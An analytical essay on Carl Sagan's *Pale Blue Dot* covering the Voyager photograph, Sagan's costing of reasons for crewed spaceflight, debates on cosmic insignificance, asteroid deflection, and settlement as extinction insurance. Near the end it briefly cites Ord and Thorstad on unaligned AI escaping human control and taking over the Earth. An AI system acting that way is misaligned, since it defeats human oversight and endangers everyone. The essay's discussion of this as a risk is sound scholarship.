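# Carl Sagan's Pale Blue Dot (1994) and the Case for Settling Other Worlds

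## The book, the photograph and the question Sagan set himself

*Pale Blue Dot*, by Carl Sagan (1994), is a popular science book about the Solar System and whether humans should settle other worlds in it. Sagan (1934–1996) was an American astronomer at Cornell University who worked on NASA's robotic planetary missions and co-founded the Planetary Society, a membership organisation that campaigns for space exploration. *Pale Blue Dot* is the sequel to his 1980 bestseller *Cosmos*. Most readers knew him from that book and its accompanying television series.

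The book's title comes from a photograph. On 14 February 1990 the spacecraft Voyager 1, which had flown past Jupiter and Saturn and was on its way out of the Solar System, turned its cameras back and photographed the Earth from about 3.7 billion miles (6 billion kilometres) away, some 40 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Each frame had 640,000 pixels, and the Earth filled less than one of them.

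### How the photograph came about

Sagan, a member of the Voyager imaging team, first proposed the picture in 1981, after the Saturn flyby. He knew it would have almost no scientific value. In chapter 1 he explains that he was thinking of the photograph of the whole Earth that the Apollo 17 astronauts took on the last crewed trip to the Moon. It clearly shows Africa and Arabia but no trace of people. Ancient astronomers had worked out that the Earth is a point compared with the heavens, but nobody had yet seen it that way. A picture from a hundred thousand times farther away would show it as one.

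According to NASA's *10 Things You Might Not Know About Voyager's Famous 'Pale Blue Dot'*, getting the photograph approved took eight years and six requests. Project staff worried that pointing a camera at the Earth would burn out its imaging tube, because the Earth appears very close to the Sun from the outer Solar System. It therefore seemed wiser to wait until the Voyagers had finished with Uranus and Neptune. After they finished in 1989, a few people still objected that the picture wasn't science.

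The objectors were right on that point. Carolyn Porco, another member of the imaging team, had been pushing the same idea since late 1983 without knowing of Sagan's proposal. She recalls in Scientific American's *How the Celebrated “Pale Blue Dot” Image Came to Be* (2020) that the project scientist advised her to find some science that an image of the Earth could do, and she couldn't think of any. A deadline settled the matter. NASA was about to lay off or reassign the technicians who wrote Voyager's commands, and its administrator, Richard Truly, stepped in to make sure the pictures were taken first.

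Porco and Candy Hansen, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, planned the exposures. Sagan had wanted a mosaic of the entire sky, but the spacecraft's tape recorder couldn't hold one, so they settled for 60 frames of six planets, the Sun and some background stars. Hansen was also the first person to see the result. She told Drake (*The first person to see the 'Pale Blue Dot' image still has it*, 2020) that she worked inward from Neptune, checking off planets, and at first could not find the Earth. Then she noticed a bright spot inside a streak of light. It showed up through all three colour filters, so it could not be dust or a blemish.

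The streak looks like a sunbeam with the Earth floating in it. It is stray sunlight that scattered inside the optics because the camera was pointing within a few degrees of the Sun. Sagan takes care to explain this because the picture was meant to show that the Earth has no special place, and the beam seems to single it out. He says a slightly earlier or later exposure would have had no beam.

Chapter 1 ends with the moral Sagan drew from the dot, that people should treat one another more kindly and look after the only home they have. He also writes in the chapter that humans have nowhere else to move, at least in the near future, a remark he has to address in the rest of the book.

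### A reason to stay or a reason to go

In the introduction, "Wanderers", Sagan writes that human beings were hunters and foragers for 99.9 percent of their history, moving on when the food ran out or the neighbours became intolerable. He suspects that natural selection gave them a taste for far-off places because good conditions in any one place never last. He uses his own family as a modern example. His grandfather Leib Gruber earned a living in Austria-Hungary by carrying travellers across the river Bug on his back, and left for New York in 1904.

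Sagan sees where the comparison fails. Leib's new country had people who spoke his language, while the planets are, as far as anyone knows, barren. No private person can afford the fare, and Sagan saw too little short-term profit to attract companies. If people go, it will be because a nation or group of nations decides that going would benefit it or the species. Governments have many other demands on their money, so Sagan asks about the urgent problems on Earth: "Should we solve those problems first? Or are they a reason for going?"

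Sagan works toward his answer gradually. The early chapters review the old claims that the Earth and its people are central to the universe. The next chapters describe the planets and moons, drawing largely on the Voyager results. Sagan then assesses the common reasons given for sending humans into space, and in the last chapters he describes how he imagines the far future there. He warns readers that he will sometimes argue with himself.

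### Chapter 16: pricing the usual reasons

Sagan argues with himself most in chapter 16, "Scaling Heaven". He wanted people on Mars, and the chapter reads as if he were checking whether he could honestly ask others to pay to send them there.

Sagan begins with the failure of the Space Exploration Initiative, which President George H. W. Bush announced in July 1989. It called for a space station, a return to the Moon and then a landing on Mars, for which Bush later set the date of 2019. Four years after the announcement, NASA had no office devoted to the plan. Sagan blames a timetable that stretched over five or so presidencies, doubts about whether NASA could do the job safely, the plan's framing as a purely national project, and the cost. Estimates for getting the first people to Mars ran as high as $500 billion. He considers any figure absurd until somebody has settled the size of the crew,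 the acceptable risk and whether the ship can make its return fuel from Martian air. Still, he guesses that an international mission might be feasible if it cost less than $100 billion and took less than 15 years from approval to launch. The reason or reasons for going therefore have to be worth between $100 billion and $500 billion in the money of the day.

He sets this against a list of what else the United States needed, including decent infrastructure, an answer to AIDS, and fewer infant deaths. He says he probably wouldn't feel so torn if the federal budget had 20 percent more discretionary money, and he doubts that even the keenest enthusiast would press for Mars if it had 20 percent less.

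Science is the most popular reason for exploring space, according to polls Sagan cites, and readers might have expected him to defend it. He gives it up almost at once, arguing that robots with better machine intelligence could answer all the necessary questions as well as astronauts could, at perhaps 10 percent of the cost.

Spinoffs, the useful inventions that come out of a space programme, are a weaker justification. Teflon and the pacemaker both came long before Apollo, though Apollo's defenders liked to credit it with the non-stick frying pan. Sagan's main objection, which would hold even if Apollo had produced these inventions, is that funding the research directly would save nearly all of the $80 billion (in 1994 money) that Apollo cost. He makes much the same argument about education. The number of science doctorates in America peaked at around the time of the first Moon landing,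 and he finds it plausible that Apollo contributed. But he doubts that a trip to Mars is a better way to produce scientists than spending the money on teachers, laboratories and scholarships.

NASA creates jobs about as efficiently as many other agencies do. Its supporters used to claim that each dollar spent on it put many more into the economy, but Sagan cites a 1994 Congressional Budget Office study that found no such special effect. He has some sympathy with the arguments that a Mars programme might keep arms manufacturers busy with something harmless or give former enemies a project to share. But he thinks the manufacturers could do something directly useful instead, and that countries can cooperate in space without sending anyone to Mars.

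Profit would greatly strengthen the case for settling other worlds, but Sagan finds none. For products made in space, he asks whether the same development money could make something comparable on Earth, and companies' reluctance to invest suggested to him that it could. Raw materials would cost too much to ship. He reports a Japanese study suggesting that Mars may have diamonds, but calls the idea of paying for the trip with them a very long shot. Some enthusiasts wanted to strip-mine the Moon for helium-3, a fuel for fusion reactors, but Sagan points out that such reactors were 50 or 100 years away. Others hoped that emigration would relieve overcrowding, but about 250,000 more people were born each day than died, so rockets would have had to carry off 250,000 people a day just to keep the population level.

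Sagan is left with many reasons, none of which he thinks is worth even $100 billion, and he asks whether many inadequate reasons can add up to an adequate one. He says perhaps they can, since five items worth $20 billion each would make $100 billion.

Adding the benefits together is legitimate, but the $20 billion is only an illustration, and Sagan's own objections imply lower real values. If there is another way to get a benefit, it should count towards a Mars mission only up to what that other way would cost. If robots can do the science for a tenth of the price, science justifies at most $10 billion of a $100 billion mission. Jobs add nothing, because other spending creates them just as well, and population relief adds nothing either. A spinoff is worth what it would have cost to develop directly, which for something like a frying pan cannot be much. Sagan does not calculate the total,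 but it seems unlikely to reach $100 billion. He recommends delaying a commitment and taking a dozen preparatory steps, most of them worthwhile anyway, such as long flights aboard the Russian station Mir, research into artificial gravity and close study of near-Earth asteroids.

He then turns to reasons that are hard to price. He argues that exploration gives the young something to hope for, puts scientific thinking in front of the public and, through projects that take decades, reminds people that there will be a future. He cites a CBS News poll in which 55 percent of Americans favoured sending astronauts to explore Mars, though the question did not mention cost, which is the point in dispute. He thinks motives like these may be why people go in the long run. He could be right about that even if the trip isn't worth the money. He seems to have recognised this himself. In a December 1994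 radio interview, rebroadcast in Science Friday's *Looking Back At The Pale Blue Dot* (2019), he granted that the longing to explore has little appeal to someone whose child is hungry.

In the same interview he named two more justifications that he thought would work in the real world, both concerning survival. Self-sustaining communities on other worlds would spread humanity's risk, and people would need to be out in space to deflect an asteroid. The book starts to supply these missing justifications in chapter 17. Since chapter 16 dismisses nearly all the others, most of the case for going depends on these two.

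### Reviews and later reputation

The trade press liked the book. Publishers Weekly's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) called it "a cogent brief for space exploration". Kirkus Reviews (1994) also thought the argument cogent, but complained that the book "lacks even the semblance of a specific plan" for becoming a space-faring civilization. Ballantine quoted only the praise from Kirkus in the front of its 1997 paperback. The complaint is a little harsh, since chapter 16 lists preparatory steps and some conditions on price and timing. However, those steps lead to an expedition, and Kirkus was asking for a plan to become a civilization that travels in space. Deseret News' *Sagan imagines our future in the cosmos* (1994) was warmer, and took survival to be Sagan's ultimate reason for sending people into space.

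Two newspaper reviews of 20 January 1995 were less friendly. In *Sagan Looks to Space For Future Salvation*, published in the Christian Science Monitor, Garfinkel (1995) called the Voyager pictures a publicity stunt and the last chapter unbridled speculation. "Stunt" is unkind, because Sagan says openly that the photograph was taken to change how people see themselves. Garfinkel's other charge, that Sagan tends to present contested theories as established fact, would matter more, but the review gives no example.

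The Los Angeles Times review *Reawakening Our Appetites for Exploring the Heavens* (1995) called the book "wan" beside *Cosmos* and accused Sagan of tempting readers with the prospect of diamonds on Mars, though he had told them it would be foolish to count on such a find. Its criticism that he romanticizes the wanderers of the past at the expense of settled people is stronger. Chapter 16 ends by asserting that humans need a frontier "for fundamental biological reasons", but the only evidence it gives is dreams of flying and the testimony of explorers.

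Advocates of spaceflight took up the second half of the book. Soon after the privately built SpaceShipOne won the Ansari X Prize in 2004, Huang, in *Sagan’s rationale for human spaceflight*, credited Sagan with a rationale that raised human spaceflight "to the highest importance", and wished that somebody would film it. The Swedish animator Erik Wernquist did so on a small scale in 2014 with *Wanderers*, a film of less than four minutes in which Sagan reads passages from the book over scenes of people on Mars and the moons of the outer planets. The Library of Congress added the audiobook to the US National Recording Registry in 2023.

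The photograph has become known independently of the book, and the people who made it tend to read it as an argument for staying on Earth. Hansen told Drake that the lesson is that "we only have one home", and that Mars is not very hospitable. Porco goes further in Scientific American, writing that she believes the effort needed to survive and flourish anywhere else cannot succeed, and that humanity's last stand may well be on Earth. She quotes the closing lines of Sagan's chapter 1 in support, but by chapter 17 he is arguing that the species must be out among the planets to survive.

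## Humility and care for the Earth

The lines Porco quotes are the end of an argument that Sagan makes in chapter 1 and fills in over the next three chapters. He asks readers to take the cosmic perspective, which means judging human affairs with the size and age of the universe in view. He never numbers his premises, but they come to roughly this:

1. The Earth is tiny and is not at the centre of the universe.
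2. Belief in a privileged place in the universe makes people cruel to outsiders and complacent about their own future.
3. Nobody is coming from elsewhere to save humanity from itself.
4. No other world is ready for people to live on.

So people should treat one another more kindly and preserve the Earth.

The last two premises are enough to support preserving the Earth, provided people care about their own fate. If humanity has only one home and can expect no outside help, it should protect that home whatever its size. The case for kindness depends much more on the second premise, which is a claim about psychology.

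Sagan argues in chapter 2 that people readily believe their own group deserves a central place in society, and that the belief in a universe made for humans has the same psychological roots as racism, sexism and nationalism. In chapter 4 he suggests that the habit came from primates' loyalty to the group of their birth and hostility to other groups, even when an outsider could hardly tell the groups apart. He thinks this behavior may have made evolutionary sense a few million years ago but is dangerous now.

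Ann Druyan, Sagan's wife and frequent co-author, contributed the thought experiment that opens chapter 2. She asks readers to stare at the dot and try to believe that God made the whole universe for one of the 10 million or so species living there, and then for only one skin colour, sex or religious group within that species. If they still find this plausible, she asks them to imagine that the inhabitants of another dot believe God made everything for them, and to consider how seriously to take that claim.

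This is a test of consistency. Most people would dismiss the aliens' claim, so they should also drop their own unless they have better evidence for it. The test would work just as well with two enormous planets. It also doesn't show that the aliens' lives are unimportant, since someone who finds their theology ridiculous can still be sorry when they go to war.

Even if prejudice and human-centred astronomy have a common root, correcting the astronomy may not reduce the prejudice. Sagan quotes an unsigned 1892 article from the British magazine The Spectator, whose author feared that people who came to see the Earth as a sort of ant-hill would attach less importance to their duties and sink into fatalism. Sagan responds that grown-ups should prefer the truth to reassuring fables. That is a good reason to accept the astronomy, but it does not show that accepting it makes anyone kinder. Chapter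 21 even contains an awkward example in Wernher von Braun, who dreamed of reaching the Moon and built V-2 rockets for the Nazis in factories that used slave labour.

### The Great Demotions

Sagan supports the first premise mostly in chapter 3, where he describes the "Great Demotions", the series of scientific findings that removed humans from a supposed central or special place. In his account, people give up one claim to importance and fall back on the next.

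The first claim was that everything circles the Earth. Copernicus challenged it in the sixteenth century, and Galileo's telescope supplied evidence against it. In the 1830s astronomers finally measured parallax, the small yearly shift in the apparent positions of nearby stars as the Earth moves round the Sun. Galileo had also seen mountains on the Moon, so the Earth was not the only world. Astronomers later found that the Sun is an ordinary star some 30,000 light-years from the middle of the Milky Way, which is one of billions of galaxies. The Milky Way isn't the centre of the expanding universe either, because astronomers in any galaxy would see the others moving away from them.

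Sagan considered the possibility that no other star had planets. In 1994 he could point to firm evidence for only three planets outside the solar system, all orbiting the remains of a dead star, and to discs of gas and dust around many young stars. Astronomers have since found thousands of planets around other stars but have not found life on any of them.

Humans have no special place in time, since by Sagan's figures 99.998 percent of the history of the universe was over before they appeared. In chapter 21 he makes one exception for people alive now, who are among the first who could destroy their species or settle other worlds. Einstein's special theory of relativity did away with the idea that the Earth's motion is a privileged standard for measuring other motion. Darwin showed that humans descend from other animals. Sagan also disputes the claim that humans still differ from animals in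 kind, because chimpanzees reason, make tools and show devotion.

The remaining items are more speculative. Humans may be the only intelligent beings in the universe, and Sagan concedes that nobody has found any others. He guesses that the universe is full of beings far more advanced than humans, partly because so many earlier claims to uniqueness have failed. He calls this a plausibility argument and says he may be wrong.

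He then asks whether people could create intelligences smarter than themselves. Computers, he writes, already did mathematics that no unaided human could manage, beat grandmasters at chess, piloted aircraft and wrote presentable short stories, though the claim about short stories was generous for 1994. He compares human uniqueness to an island where the tide comes a little further ashore each year. He asks what would be possible in the following decades and centuries if people had got so far at such an early stage, and what would happen when smart machines could make smarter machines, but he leaves the question open. His subject here is human pride, and he doesn't discuss whether such machines might be dangerous.

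Sagan turns last to the strong anthropic principle, the idea that the laws of nature are as they are so that humans would eventually exist. He compares its supporters to a bridge player who wins the first hand and concludes that a god of bridge arranged the cards. He adds that rocks need essentially the same laws, so one could equally say that the universe exists for rocks. He ends with the physicist Andrei Linde's theory that our universe is one of an immense number, in which case even the universe would not be special.

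Losing the centre of the universe may not have been a demotion. Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, points out that the traditional view put hell in the middle of the Earth, and that Dante put Satan at the centre of the universe. Sagan himself mentions in chapter 2 that philosophers thought the heavens perfect and the Earth corrupt, which would make the centre a strange place of honour.

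### Size, position, rarity and value

Even if humanity has lost its central place in the universe, that may have no bearing on how much people matter. Kahane, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that size and location have no effect on value. On size, he quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that Isaac Newton was much smaller than a hippopotamus. Pain is bad because of how it feels, so a given pain is equally bad whether the universe is small or infinite, and whether it is felt at the center or the edge.

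Rarity is different because it can make a thing worth more. Kahane's example is a broken antique statue, which is more precious if few others like it exist. But rarity only adds to the worth of something that people already have reason to value, so a pile of gravel isn't worth more for being unique.

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that worrying about cosmic significance was a muddle. He held that to be significant from the point of view of the universe is to have value independently of what anyone cares about, and that in a world without God there is no such value. Kahane doesn't think this can be what troubles people who look at the night sky, because if objective value does not exist, it would be just as absent from a tiny universe.

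Kahane suggests that the trouble comes from confusing value with significance, meaning how much attention something deserves given everything else in view. A stain on a suit may be a nuisance, but it deserves no attention from someone who has just witnessed a tragedy. When people picture the whole universe, they imagine competing with all of it for attention, and they expect to lose. He answers that nearly all of it is empty. A person crying out in pain in a huge vacant hall is harder to hear than one in a cupboard, but the pain matters just as much. Humans are immensely significant if there is no other intelligent life, because there is little else to care about, but their significance is diluted if there is a great deal of it.

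On this account, most of the Great Demotions don't bear on human significance, because they concern size and position. Knowing whether humans are alone would settle the matter, but Sagan leaves that question open. In chapter 3 he uses his guess about advanced aliens to encourage humility, and in chapter 1 he encourages care for the Earth because it is the only world known to have life. He can say both while nobody knows the answer, but if his guess is right, the Earth is less rare than the case for care suggests.

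### From smallness to kindness

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen loves Sagan's passage about the dot but thinks it comes very close to nihilism, the view that nothing matters. Sagan writes of the generals and emperors who spilled rivers of blood to become momentary masters of a fraction of a dot. In *Pale Blue Dot Redux*, Nielsen argues that if their ambition is silly because the dot is small, worrying about a child's schooling or how to cook roast beef must be sillier still. Sagan then calls for more kindness, which Nielsen considers inconsistent. He asks whether ants have to be kind to one another because they are small, and argues that if winning glory doesn't matter because it happens on a tiny scale, neither does loving anyone.

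Sagan implicitly answers part of this. Glory depends on comparison. An emperor wants to rule something vast, and if it turns out to be a speck, he has won less than he thought. As Kahane's argument shows, pain doesn't depend on comparison in that way, so the photograph diminishes the emperor's gains but not his victims' losses. Unfortunately, this only works against wars for glory. People who fight for food or freedom want things that are worth just as much on a small planet.

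Hughes (2017), in *Do we matter in the cosmos?*, disagrees with Kahane about where the feeling of insignificance comes from, because his own feeling doesn't go away when he imagines a universe with nobody else in it. If anything, it gets worse. He thinks people are noticing their lack of causal power, since almost all of space is beyond their control and would carry on without them. To show that causal power has nothing to do with value, he describes a mass of warm, moist air that turns a storm into a hurricane over land where nothing lives. The air is significant to a meteorologist, but it does neither good nor harm.

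Hughes accepts that humans are insignificant in this causal sense but sees no reason to despair. He argues that power is useful only as a means to other things, and that friendship, justice and art do not depend on controlling distant galaxies. His diagnosis rests largely on introspection, and other people may feel differently. His point about power is stronger, and it applies well to Sagan's emperors, who treated power as an end in itself. Criticizing them for this does not belittle a parent's love for a child.

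In *Just a pale blue dot*, Bayne (2025) asks whether the feeling is an insight or an illusion, like the brief fear of someone who sees a plastic snake. He contrasts the Voyager picture with Earthrise, the 1968 Apollo 8 photograph in which the Earth looks full of life beside a barren Moon. Both show the same planet, so the difference in feeling must depend a good deal on what each picture emphasizes. Bayne also imagines a camera that detects consciousness and marks each planet that has it with a red dot. In its picture of the Solar System, the Earth might be the most conspicuous object.

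He doubts it would stand out in a picture of the whole universe. There may be as many as 50 quintillion habitable planets, and he supposes that conscious life exists on one in every billion planets with life, which gives 50 billion red dots. The calculation assumes that every habitable planet has life, but nobody knows what fraction does.

Denyse O'Leary, a journalist who writes about faith and science, quotes the calculation in Mind Matters' *A Challenge to Pale Blue Dot-ology* and replies that 50 billion conscious planets would be 50 billion significant planets. Her main objection is that distance shows nothing about significance. Nobody would think less of the Louvre after seeing it from the stratosphere, and Tutankhamun's tomb matters more than the sand around it. This is fair, and Kahane makes much the same point without any religious premise.

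O'Leary also suspects that writers in Sagan's tradition use the size of the universe to belittle human achievements and to make science look like the property of atheists. Sagan does argue in chapter 4 that the evidence doesn't require a designer, but he also says that people are right to be proud of what they have discovered. Belief in God may not help O'Leary's case as much as she expects. Kahane argues that a perfect being would threaten human importance far more than empty space does, because humans would have negligible value compared with it.

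A Christian blogger offers a gentler reply in *Earth as a pale blue dot*, on the site Is there a God?, citing the medieval mystic Julian of Norwich. Julian had a vision of a hazelnut-sized thing in her palm and learned that it was everything God had made. The blogger also suggests that most people are inclined to care for anything vulnerable, so a small, fragile-looking Earth makes them want to protect it. That may well be how the photograph moves people, but it doesn't show that the feeling is justified.

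Nielsen repairs the argument by supplying the justification directly, taking it as an axiom that human lives matter. The generals are then wrong because of what they do to people, however small the battlefield. He edits Sagan's text to match. He cuts the call for kindness and the lines about self-importance and human conceits, but keeps the call to preserve the Earth. He admits that the result is much less stirring. To recover some of the lost connection between the cosmos and human life, he suggests setting the view from space beside other views of the same reality, such as the tree of life and the 100 trillion connections in a human brain. He only sketches this idea, and it also has a problem, because an obligation to be kind doesn't follow from complexity any more than from size.

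Sagan's book contains a better reply. At the end of chapter 4, he writes that the significance of human lives depends only on human wisdom and courage, and he calls people "the custodians of life's meaning". On this reading, the demotions take away a status that people thought the universe had given them and leave them responsible for deciding what to value. The rarity of life makes that responsibility heavier. Sagan says in the introduction that one can survey dozens of worlds and find life on only one. Kahane reaches a similar conclusion from nearly the opposite starting point. He writes that if humans are alone, their importance is a burden and a great responsibility, and their mistake is not taking their existence seriously enough.

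This clears Sagan of nihilism but does not quite establish his case for kindness. He tells readers who crave a cosmic purpose to find themselves "a worthy goal", and a conqueror may believe he has found one. To rule out conquest, Sagan needs a standard of worth that the conqueror can't choose for himself. Nielsen's axiom would do, since it covers the conqueror's victims. But if Sagan accepts it, his case for kindness rests mostly on the axiom and little on the smallness of the Earth.

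### The unapologetic chauvinist

Sagan goes on to propose that humans settle other worlds. In chapter 2 he used the word "chauvinisms" for the deadly prejudices that plague the species. In chapter 21 he asks what right humans have to occupy and alter other planets, and declares himself "an unapologetic human chauvinist". His reason is that, as far as anyone can tell, the rest of the Solar System doesn't contain so much as a microbe. He writes that if there were life there, humans would put it in imminent danger, and he might be persuaded that this partly offsets the benefit of settlement. He had been stricter in *Cosmos*, where he said that Mars should belong to the Martians even if they were only microbes.

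The two positions are consistent if the other worlds are lifeless. People can deny that the universe exists for their benefit without believing that they owe anything to bare rock. But this justification for settlement depends on how thoroughly people have searched for life, and nobody has yet drilled deep into Mars or looked beneath the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa.

Expansion is harder to reconcile with humility as a character trait. Sagan admits in chapter 22 that plans to remake planets call to mind the Tower of Babel, and he worries that he is ignoring his own warnings about human fallibility. He answers that a species that gains power without wisdom will destroy itself, so those who reach other stars will be more prudent than people are now. That is possible, but a species bent on conquest might also be cautious enough to survive the journey.

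Sagan expects each settlement to be proud of its own world, its customs and even its hereditary traits, and to exaggerate its differences from the others. He welcomes this diversity because it would help the species survive, although in chapter 2 he treats pride in an accident of birth as a source of hatred. He hopes a shared affection for the Earth will hold the settlements together. He also notes that the people in space, who would be protecting the Earth from asteroids, would have the advantage in any serious dispute with it.

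## Settling other worlds as insurance against extinction

Sagan rejects science, spinoffs and profit in chapter 16 as reasons for sending people to other worlds, so he needs a reason that robots or cheaper programmes on Earth can't satisfy. He looks for one in the near-Earth asteroids, whose orbits come close to the Earth's. Chapter 18, "The Marsh of Camarina", takes its title from a Greek city in Sicily whose people drained a marsh to stop a plague. The plague ended, but the marsh had been keeping out their enemies, and in 552 B.C. an army from Syracuse crossed the dry ground and killed everyone. Sagan fears that defending the Earth against asteroids could likewise remove one danger and expose people to another.

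### Asteroids and the deflection dilemma

Small asteroids greatly outnumber large ones, so the worst impacts are also the rarest. By Sagan's figures, an object about 70 metres across hits the Earth every few hundred years, with the energy of the largest nuclear weapon ever exploded. One more than 2 kilometres across arrives about every million years and would kill a significant fraction of humanity. He thinks that anything above several hundred metres could threaten civilization, and that such impacts come about 200,000 years apart, which makes the chance roughly 1 in 2,000 per century. (Later in the chapter he puts the chance of a mass-killing impact in the next century at almost 1 in 1,000, which doesn't fit his own interval.)

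These are the odds of losing a civilization. Human extinction is much less likely. Sagan estimates that a body at least 10 kilometres across, like the one that killed the dinosaurs, hits Earth about once in a hundred million years, a chance of 1 in a million per century. Some people might survive even that. Gottlieb (2019), in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, quotes the philosopher Ian Stoner's remark that the impact killed the dinosaurs "because they lacked blankets".

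The obvious precaution is to learn how to push asteroids aside. In 1994 the most seriously discussed method was to explode a series of nuclear weapons near the asteroid and check its orbit after each one. The deflection dilemma is that anyone who can reliably push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push a harmless one towards it. Sagan worked this out with Steven Ostro of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and they published it in 1994 in a short piece in Nature, *Dangers of asteroid deflection*, and a longer article, *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*.

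Their example was 1991OA, an asteroid about a kilometre across that will come within 4.5 million kilometres of the Earth's orbit in 2070. They and two colleagues calculated that about 60 megatons of explosions, which a few existing warheads could supply, would be enough to make it hit the Earth. At the time astronomers had catalogued only about 100 of an estimated 2,000 near-Earth asteroids of that size, so an attacker might have had to wait a century for a suitable one. Sagan thought that once the catalogue was complete, someone might choose an asteroid, alter its orbit and crash it into the Earth within a year.

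Sagan argues that someone might deliberately steer an asteroid toward the Earth, even if only a madman would do it, because madmen sometimes run countries. He cites Hitler, who ordered the destruction of Germany itself in 1945. Hitler's subordinates didn't carry out the order, but Sagan imagines a dictatorship that deceives its engineers by telling them that the asteroid is already heading for the Earth, that they are pushing it away, and that they must keep the work secret to prevent panic.

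Sagan responds to this dilemma by comparing timescales. A large impact is probably a very long way off, while somebody could misuse deflection technology within decades of its invention. He would therefore track the asteroids now, send robots to study a few of them, explain the danger honestly to the public, and leave every orbit alone until political institutions are much more trustworthy, which he expects to take at least decades and probably centuries. Sagan and Ostro give a rule that is easier to apply because nobody has to judge when politics has become safe enough. They would wait until somebody finds an asteroid on a collision course, since a good survey should give many decades of warning.

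Waiting works badly for long-period comets, which fall in from beyond the outermost planet with only a few months' warning. Sagan and Ostro estimate that comets may account for as much as a quarter of the serious hazard. They concede that a defence against long-period comets would probably cost more than the world could afford, and think it would bring even less acceptable risks.

The case for delay also depends on how likely misuse is, and Sagan gives no figure for that. *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, from Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, argues that he overstated the danger. An asteroid takes months or years to arrive, is hard to hide, works only once, and may ruin the attacker's own country. Aiming one at Earth is also harder than deflecting it, because hitting a small planet takes more precision than missing it. People who want to kill everybody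 have cheaper options, such as engineered diseases.

The argument that attackers have cheaper options damages Sagan's case most, because it applies to the madmen he feared as well as to ordinary generals. He and Ostro had already granted that aiming an asteroid is harder than deflecting one, though not by orders of magnitude. Founders Pledge also argues that the intended victims could push the asteroid away again, but they would need a deflection system ready, and under Sagan's policy they wouldn't have one.

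Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, takes a view between the two in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Founders Pledge quotes his judgement that "no other existential risk is as well-handled" as asteroids and comets. Ord considers a self-inflicted impact extremely unlikely but says it may still be a bigger risk than a natural one. He suggests that nuclear explosions might be the best deflection method to develop, since they can knock an asteroid off course but are too crude to aim it at a particular country. That limitation would deter a general, but not Sagan's madman, who doesn't care which country he hits.

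### Robots or people

Even if Sagan is right that humanity must eventually be able to move asteroids, the chapter gives little support for the further claim that people must live in space to do it. He writes that on an issue of this importance he does not think "we will be content with purely robotic means", which is a prediction about how people will feel. In chapter 16 he applied a stricter standard to the scientific case for sending astronauts, rejecting it because robots were cheaper.

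Robots have since done much of this work too. On 26 September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 151 metres wide that circles a larger one. *First Images Reveal Results of NASA’s Asteroid-Smashing Mission* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit of about 11 hours and 55 minutes by roughly 32 minutes. In November 2026 the European Space Agency published close-up pictures from another robot in *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact*. They show that DART flattened one face of the asteroid and left a crater across it. Sagan worried that nobody knew how different asteroids would respond to a blow, and people are now finding out without leaving Earth.

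DART doesn't prove that robots could handle every asteroid threat. An asteroid a kilometre wide would have nearly 300 times the mass of Dimorphos if it were equally dense, and might need a much harder push. But that would take a heavier spacecraft or a nuclear warhead, and neither needs a crew. Engineers at the asteroid might do better than robots at a complicated job with little warning, but Sagan doesn't argue this.

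Astronomers have also carried out much of the survey he wanted. Sagan and Ostro reported an estimate that six telescopes could find more than 95 percent of kilometre-sized objects within 30 years for $300 million. NASA now counts 874 near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, roughly 95 percent of the estimated total, and estimates that about 50 are still missing. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that astronomers had located only about 40 percent of some 25,000 asteroids wider than 140 metres, and that nobody had a system ready to deflect them. NASA plans to look for the rest with a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, which Mainzer (2023) says should find most of them within five years.

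Whether on principle or for lack of money, the world is more or less following Sagan and Ostro's advice to watch the sky and keep no deflection system on standby. None of this has required a settlement. Asteroids, Sagan's first missing justification, are a good reason to build telescopes and a fair reason to build robotic spacecraft, but they do little to justify sending people.

### Many worlds instead of one

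Sagan's second justification, in chapter 21, is that self-sustaining settlements, which could survive indefinitely without supplies from Earth, would protect the species even if nobody prevented the disaster. This insurance argument doesn't depend on who pushes the asteroid. It assumes that such settlements are possible, that most disasters would strike only one world, and that communities with different environments, technologies and values would be unlikely to fail in the same way. Sagan adds that the cost is modest and that settlements would also protect against dangers nobody has thought of yet.

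The protection gained by settling several worlds depends heavily on disasters striking them separately, as a hypothetical example shows. If three worlds each have an independent 10 percent chance of destruction over some period, the chance of losing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. Adding a 5 percent chance of a disaster that destroys every world at once raises the total to 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001), or about 5.1 percent.

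That is still much lower than the 14.5 percent risk that a single world would face from both dangers. Most of the improvement comes from adding a second world, which lowers the risk to about 6 percent. More worlds hardly help, and even a hundred could not get the risk below 5 percent. Halving the shared danger, however, would cut the total risk for three worlds to about 2.6 percent.

Sagan knew that some natural disasters could affect more than one planet. In chapter 22 he mentions comet showers, a nearby supernova and violent outbursts from the Sun, and concludes that people must eventually leave the Solar System. Ord is concerned with correlated risks, which are more likely to strike other settlements if they strike one. Most of his examples are human-made. War, disease and tyranny can spread from world to world. He thinks a few dangers would probably destroy every settlement, including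 unaligned artificial intelligence, a system that escapes human control and pursues its own goals. He thinks settlement would help against uncorrelated risks but would be far from sufficient.

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses Ord's estimates to show how small that help might be. Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at about 1 in 10,000 and the total existential risk at 1 in 6. If settling Mars removed every natural risk, the total would fall from 16.67 percent to 16.66 percent. If it also removed the risk from climate change, which Ord puts at 1 in 1,000, the total would still be above 16.5 percent. Ord's figures are informed guesses, but the objection would hold even if they were wrong by a factor of ten.

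Most of the risk in Ord's estimate comes from engineered diseases and artificial intelligence. Thorstad doubts that a machine that had taken over the Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". He also doubts that people who had designed a disease to kill everyone on Earth would be unable to get it to another planet.

He is more convincing about the machine than about the disease. A group bent on killing everyone might well send its pathogen to Mars, but a pathogen that escaped from a laboratory would have to survive a journey of months among passengers who would fall ill on the way. Nuclear war also doesn't fit neatly into Thorstad's division between natural and human-made risks because, as Gottlieb points out, a war on Earth wouldn't have to spread to Mars. Distance can protect against some human-made disasters, though probably not against artificial intelligence, the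 risk that worries Ord most.

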